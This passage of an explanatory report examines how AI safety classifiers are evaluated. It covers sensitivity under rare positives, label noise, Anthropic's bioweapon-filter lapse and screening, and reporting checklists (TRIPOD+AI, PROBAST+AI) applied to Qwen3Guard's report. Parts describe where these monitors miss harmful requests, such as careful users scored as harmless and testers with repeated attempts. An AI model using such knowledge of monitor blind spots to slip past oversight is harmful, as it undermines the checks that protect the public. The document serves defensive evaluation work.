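| 100,000 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 300,000 | 1.5 | 90% |

To meet the usual standard for external validation, reviewers would need 100 to 200 dangerous cases. To find that many by random sampling, they would have to label one to two million conversations. At a minute each, one million would take a full-time reviewer more than eight years, and the labelling would expose the private conversations of a great many harmless users.

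Reviewers can save effort by reading a larger share of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this. If four of the five misses were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, reading all 10,000 would show that sensitivity was at most 95/99, or 96%. But a small random sample of the rest would almost certainly not include the fifth miss, which the classifier confidently scored as harmless and which could be the work of a careful user.

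Another option is to have a language model screen all the traffic. Anthropic did this after finding that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors had generated about 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 screened every message from a person and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

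This is reassuring about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. The Next Web mentions no random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag, so the same bias could affect the screening model. Because red teams were trying to produce harmful content, Anthropic could have counted how many of the biological red-teaming transcripts Sonnet 5 didn't flag. That would have given a rough estimate of the model's sensitivity, at least to the kinds of request that red teams write.

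### Errors in the labels

All these calculations assume that reviewers label conversations correctly. When positives are rare, small labelling errors can make a good classifier look terrible.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this for radiology, where researchers use language models to extract diagnoses from written reports. In one simulation, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had the disease, and a perfect diagnostic model identified them all. The labels had a specificity of 90%, so they wrongly marked 900 healthy patients as ill. Measured against those labels, the perfect model found only 1,000 of 1,900 cases, a sensitivity of 53%. (The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but that would produce 69%.) Errors in the other direction had little effect. Even when the labels missed 10% of the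 true cases, the model's measured specificity stayed above 98%.

With 100 dangerous conversations in a million, labels would need to be far better than that. Even if reviewers wrongly called only 0.1% of the harmless conversations dangerous, they would add about 1,000 false cases to the 100 real ones, and a perfect classifier would have a measured sensitivity of 9%. This assumes that the classifier and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both mistook the same news discussions for weapons research, measured sensitivity would be too high.

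The weighting used to correct verification bias also magnifies labelling errors. Suppose reviewers read 200,000 unflagged conversations, find the one real miss, and wrongly label 20 harmless ones as dangerous. Each of these 21 conversations stands for about five unflagged ones, so the estimated sensitivity is 95/(95 + 105), or 48%. Specialists can correct this mistake by rechecking only the 21 conversations.

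Even specialists may not be able to decide how some conversations should be labeled. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that Anthropic had stopped several scientists from using Claude for biological research that could aid weapons development. The company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to the Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

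### What companies publish and outsiders can check

Anthropic's later disclosures give more detail about false alarms than about misses. It released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained version cut these switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either medicine or weapons), but it gave no miss rate. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the cybersecurity classifiers raised fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on another model, Opus 5.

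Figures like these also depend on the policy. Anthropic intends to keep blocking dual-use requests in virology and toxicology, and many of these presumably come from ordinary researchers. If such requests count as true positives, positives are fairly common and the PPV may be high. If only attempts to build a weapon count, the same decisions give a very low PPV.

Outsiders can estimate a classifier's false-alarm rate by sending harmless prompts and counting refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes such a test with multiple-choice exam questions, and warns that the company can change the classifier at any time without changing the model. The result also applies only to exam questions, which are not a random sample of what people ask.

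Testing for misses is much harder. An outsider would need realistic dangerous prompts, and the company might reasonably close the account that sent them. Few people can write such prompts, and most of those who can should not share them. Published counts of what a classifier caught do not show what it missed. For example, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, and 2,018 of them came from a classifier for material not already in databases. An increase in the classifier's count could mean more abuse, more users or a better classifier.

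Some outsiders have more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers access to its systems at various stages of development. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports a pilot the company ran that year, in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR studied how people use Claude. A similar arrangement could let outside reviewers draw and label the random sample of unflagged conversations, although their sample would also contain few harmful conversations that the classifier had missed.

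### A secret test set

An outside body could avoid that shortage by writing its own dangerous prompts and keeping them secret. The NNSA came close to this role, but it supplied the examples from which Anthropic generated the test and then helped refine the classifier. If the agency instead ran secret prompts and reported only the totals, Anthropic could not accidentally train on the prompts, as the developers of the Polish classifier Baszta did with one of their benchmarks, or keep adjusting the classifier until it passed. The prompts could also draw on knowledge too sensitive to share with the company.

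About 200 dangerous prompts would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within 3 percentage points, but finding that many in live traffic would take two million conversations. If the same body tested several companies' classifiers, it would apply one definition of harm to all of them, so the results would be comparable. It could also repeat the test after every update.

The test prompts would be hard to keep secret. Sending a prompt to a company's ordinary service puts it in the company's records, so the testers would need either a secure environment, like the one the NNSA used for its red-teaming, or new prompts each time. They would also need thousands of harmless prompts about nuclear subjects to measure false alarms, including questions about that month's news.

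The result would still measure sensitivity only on prompts that experts wrote. Real users with dangerous aims may ask less openly, spread their questions over many conversations, or know too little to ask what an expert would. The testers could check how closely the secret prompts resemble those of real users by comparing them with confirmed cases from live traffic, but these include only the cases the classifier caught.

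## Clinical reporting standards applied to a guard model's report

Anthropic does not say whether it tested its nuclear classifier on prompts already used to refine it, so readers cannot tell how far to trust the reported sensitivity of 94.8%. Papers on clinical prediction models have long had similar gaps, and medical researchers have responded with checklists of what every such paper should include.

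### The TRIPOD checklists

*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (TRIPOD; Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) introduced the main checklist, which has 22 items. Authors should state where their data came from and when they collected it, which patients they included, how they defined the outcome, and how many patients had it. They should report performance with confidence intervals and publish the full model, so that others can calculate its predictions. Authors validating an existing model should also describe how the new data differ from the development data.

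The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced this checklist and covers both regression and machine learning. Collins, Moons and colleagues chose its 27 items after two survey rounds, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a final meeting. Two items are especially relevant to safety classifiers. Under the first, developers who changed the balance of positive and negative cases for training should explain why and describe any later recalibration. Under the second, developers whose model outputs a label should explain how they chose the threshold.

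A third checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, is for data from several hospitals, regions or studies. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* lists its 19 items. Authors who follow the checklist should report the model's performance overall and for each hospital, with an interval around every figure, and how much performance varies between hospitals. Developers who test a guard model on several datasets could report the same results, with datasets in place of hospitals.

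Collins and colleagues wrote TRIPOD+AI mainly for non-generative models and did not consider systems like ChatGPT. A guard model is a language model, but it works as a classifier, so most of the TRIPOD+AI items still make sense. Researchers have since produced TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models in medicine. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using TRIPOD-LLM when designing a study as well as when writing it up.

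### Complete reporting and sound methods

A paper can satisfy every TRIPOD item and still describe a bad study, because the checklists do not measure quality, as their authors acknowledge. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate tool for assessing quality.

PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 about how developers built a model and 18 about how someone tested it. They cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome, and the analysis. For example, one is whether there is evidence that no information leaked from the training data into the test data. The reader answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", and then rates each area as a low, high or unclear concern. A single "no" does not determine the rating. A model without an external test can still be rated at low risk of bias if its developers had a large dataset and soundly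 validated the model on that data.

Risk of bias is the risk that reported performance is systematically too high or too low. Moons and colleagues distinguish it from the quality of the model, by analogy with a drug that a company manufactures once but researchers can test many times. A low score for a badly built model can be trustworthy, and a careless test can inflate the score of even a well-built model.

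The reader also rates applicability, or whether the study matches the intended use. A test on provocative prompts may accurately measure how a guard model handles such prompts but be of little use to a bank whose customers mostly ask about their accounts.

Qwen3Guard's average F1 of 90.0 illustrates how the two tools differ. Qwen calculated it using the better of the model's two modes on each benchmark and disclosed this under the table, which meets the reporting standard. A reader using PROBAST+AI should still object, because picking the better mode for each benchmark makes the average too high.

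### An audit of Qwen3Guard's report

Qwen's report is more informative than many. *TRACE* (2026), which compares the training data of guard models, lists the data for three later versions of Llama Guard and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard as wholly or partly in-house, and gives no number of examples for any of them.

The table below applies TRIPOD+AI to Qwen's safety policy and the main-text sections on the generative version of the model, which classifies a complete prompt or reply. It leaves out the appendices and the streaming version, which checks a reply as the chatbot writes it. TRIPOD+AI item numbers are in brackets.

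| Item | What Qwen reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (3b) | Moderation of prompts and replies for "global LLM deployments", at two levels of strictness | Uses for which the model is unsuitable |
| Data sources and dates (5a, 5b) | "over 1.19M positive and negative samples", both human-annotated and synthetic, with shares by language | Dates, the origin of the human-written texts, and the share that is synthetic |
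| Selection of examples (6b) | Seed prompts for each harm category, which language models used to write more | Where the seed prompts came from |
| Definition of harm (8a) | Nine categories with definitions, and three levels of severity | Nothing important |
| Labelling (8b) | A vote among Qwen models, whose labels had "an F1 score exceeding 0.9" against human ones | Who the human labellers were and how often they agreed |
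| Overlap between training and test data (a PROBAST+AI question) | None found | A search for test items in the training data |
| Number of positives (20a, 21) | 862 of 1,412 prompts and 2,019 of 4,038 replies in Qwen's political test set | Numbers for the training data and the public test sets |
| Threshold (15) | Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe | A choice of mode for each benchmark before testing |
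| Calibration (12e, 23a) | None found | A comparison of predicted probabilities with observed frequencies |
| Results by source (23a) | F1 for each dataset and for many languages | Confidence intervals |
| Access to the model (22) | Free weights under an open licence, and the instructions the model receives | Nothing important |

The report fully covers two of the eleven items, partly covers seven, and has nothing on two. The Qwen team may have done work that it did not report, such as removing test items from its training data. But a reader using PROBAST+AI would have to answer "no information" to the question about leakage.

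Some of the gaps would take only a line to fill, such as the counts Qwen gives for the political test set. From those counts, a reader can work out that 61% of the prompts are harmful and that flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 75.8. Qwen3Guard scored well above that, at 88.6, but PolyGuard, the best competitor, scored 48.3, which is worse than flagging every prompt. Readers can't make this comparison for the public test sets from the main text alone.

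Confidence intervals would discourage readers from overinterpreting small differences. On SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts, all harmful, PolyGuard's F1 score was 100.0 and the largest Qwen3Guard's was 99.5 in strict mode, a difference of one prompt. Qwen reports that a final round of label cleaning raised its mid-sized model's F1 on prompts by an average of 0.47 points in strict mode. The gain was 3.3 points on ToxicChat and between −0.2 and +0.4 on the other six datasets, so ToxicChat accounts for nearly all of the average gain. Reporting variation between sources, an item in TRIPOD-Cluster, would make this easier to see.

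### Errors that a checklist misses

The report gives two different scores for the same model on the same test. In the main results, the mid-sized Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 85.6 on WildGuard's prompts in strict mode. In the comparison before and after label cleaning, its score is 88.4. A reporting checklist would not reveal the discrepancy, because both figures are reported.

Qwen's account of the "controversial" label is also inconsistent. The team split its training data in half. On each half, it trained one model that leaned towards "safe" and one that leaned towards "unsafe", then used both to label the other half. It labelled a text controversial when the two models disagreed. The team created these leanings by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe training examples. Qwen first says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, as one would expect, but then says that the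 model with extra safe examples was the strict one. One of these statements must be wrong, and anyone repeating the procedure would have to guess which.

Qwen's policy defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement among people, but the labeling procedure finds content on which two models disagree. The models might disagree about a text that is clear to a person, or both confidently label a text safe when people are divided on it. Qwen checked its models' labels against human ones, but does not report separately how well the controversial label matched people's disagreements.

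### Explaining a threshold

Other developers show how little space it takes to explain a threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes guardrail classifiers trained on Aegis2.0 and gives two thresholds for them. The first maximizes the Youden index:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

The second is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier misses none of the harmful examples in that dataset.

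The report states both rules, so readers can judge them. The Youden index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a point of sensitivity is one harmful prompt and a point of specificity is 99 harmless ones. The rule therefore treats one missed harmful prompt as equal to 99 false alarms, which may or may not suit a company.

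The second threshold guarantees nothing about new prompts. If a developer sets it using 1,000 harmful prompts that the classifier was not trained on, the next harmful prompt from the same source still has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring lower than all of them. The chance could be much higher for a prompt from another source.

McKinney and colleagues recommend fixing the threshold in advance if users will see only a yes-or-no answer. The Qwen team could have followed this advice by choosing a mode for each benchmark based on that benchmark's written policy before running the test.

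### Items that need rewording

Most TRIPOD+AI items need no changes for a guard model. Developers can report intended use, data sources, dates, the number of positives, thresholds, calibration and funding just as they would for a sepsis model. Other items use clinical terms that need a counterpart:

| Clinical term | Counterpart for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Patients and eligibility criteria | Texts, whoever or whatever wrote them, and the rules for including them |
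| Hospitals | Datasets, products or user bases |
| Predictors | Everything the classifier reads, such as earlier messages and its own instructions |
| Treatments received | Filters and refusal training already in place when the developer collected the texts |
| Follow-up | How much of the later conversation the labellers saw |
| Sociodemographic groups | The same groups, plus languages and dialects |

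The row on treatments is less obvious than the others. If a company collects prompts from a product that already has a filter, some users will have abandoned or reworded certain requests. A classifier tested on those prompts may perform differently on a product without a filter.

Results by language matter because changing a setting can reduce performance much more in one language than in another. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, switching the largest Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowered its F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. A company that tested only in English could choose the loose mode without knowing how much worse it performs in Arabic.

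In a clinical study, the people who decide whether a patient has the disease should ideally be blinded to the values of the predictors. Labellers have to read the prompt, which is the classifier's input, so they should be blinded to the classifier's score instead. When a language model does the labelling, developers should also say how closely it is related to the classifier. Qwen3Guard is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and Qwen used Qwen models to label its training data, so they may all misjudge the same texts. The public test sets can reveal some of these errors because other teams labelled them.

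### Items that TRIPOD lacks

A guard model's report should include the full harm policy with a date or version number, although clinical checklists have no item for this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers generated its training data from a written policy, and argues that a guard model is only as useful as the policy boundary it learns. If the developers revise such a policy, the old test labels may no longer be right.

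Qwen's report also doesn't identify the language model being screened. Detectors can do much worse on one chatbot's writing than on another's, as the hate speech results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed. Qwen names several of the models that wrote its training replies, but says only that the texts in its reasoning test came from "existing reasoning models".

Stating the classifier's version matters most for commercial services, which can change without notice. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests many such systems and identifies several by dated versions, such as "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001". It also reports that Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, ran with its default policy. But it lists OpenAI's moderation tool as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that may refer to a different model next year. With a test date, readers would at least know how old the result is.

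If a language model produced the test labels, the report should name it and say how well it agrees with people, because the choice of model can greatly affect the results. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether a special prompt made chatbots give fewer overconfident medical answers, using 1,200 pairs of answers. The share of answers labeled unsafe fell by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano did the labeling, but by 13.1 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Three physicians then reviewed samples without seeing either model's labels. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged all the answers they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe.

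Afrasyab found no established guideline for this kind of study, so he combined parts of several medical guidelines and published a completed checklist with the paper. Developers of guard models could do the same without waiting for a checklist of their own.

The hardest addition to the clinical standards is information about users who adapt to the model, which a sepsis model's report does not need to provide about patients. Readers of a guard model's report need to know whether the people who wrote the test prompts could query the classifier, how many attempts they had, and whether they wrote the prompts before or after its release. If they had several attempts, the report should give the share of people who got a prompt past the classifier as well as the share of prompts that got past it.

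### Do reporting guidelines work?

Clinical prediction models were poorly reported before the TRIPOD checklist came out in 2015. That year, Collins and colleagues cited reviews of 47 papers on cancer models, 39 on diabetes models, and 71 papers from six leading medical journals. All three reviews found important details missing. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* later scored papers from 2014 and found that the median paper adequately reported 44% of the checklist's items.

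It is not clear that the checklist has helped much. In 2024, Collins and colleagues cited 16 reviews, most of them of machine learning models, that found incomplete reporting. In one review of 152 studies, the median study reported only 39% of TRIPOD's items. The two percentages come from different kinds of paper, so they do not show that reporting got worse. They also do not show what reporting would have been like without TRIPOD. A better test would compare journals that enforce the checklist with similar journals that do not. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides an updated scoring system that researchers could use to test whether the 2024 version of the checklist does better.

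Enforcement may be the weak point in applying these standards to guard models. McKinney and colleagues say that many journals now require reporting guidelines, and Collins and colleagues want authors to submit a completed checklist that shows where each item appears. An editor can then return a paper that leaves items out. Companies often publish guard-model reports themselves, so no editor has to approve them. Customers could have a similar effect by refusing to buy a classifier without a completed checklist, but free models like Qwen3Guard have no buyers.

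Better reporting also would not fix the flaws in how many studies are conducted. Moons and colleagues cite reviews in which most studies of AI prediction models were both badly reported and badly conducted, with problems such as small samples and overfitting. A company could truthfully complete every item on a reporting checklist after testing its guard model on only 50 easy prompts.

Disclosure still lets outsiders correct some of the problems. Because Qwen published the scores for both modes, readers can recalculate its average for either one. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* warns that missing information can prevent independent validation. Qwen avoided this by releasing the model, so outsiders can fill several of the gaps in its report with their own tests. Those tests cannot supply the missing details about the training data, and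 outsiders cannot run them on a classifier that a company keeps private.

### Disclosure rules

Governments can require disclosure where journals and customers do not, although Moons and colleagues describe the use of clinical prediction models as "largely unregulated". One exception was HTI-1, a US certification rule for health-record software. From January 2025, companies with certified software, such as Epic, had to show hospitals a standard set of facts about the predictive models they supplied, including who had tested a model on outside data, where that data came from, and how well the model had performed. The rule did not require an external test, and a company without results could say that the information was unavailable. Even that answer would have been useful to a hospital choosing a sepsis model. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements.

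The rules for AI companies are less specific about classifiers. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories with the most capable models to describe their evaluations and safety measures to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither specifies any figures that a company must report for a safety classifier, such as sensitivity on outside data. Both also focus on the most capable models, so a small open guard model would normally fall outside them.
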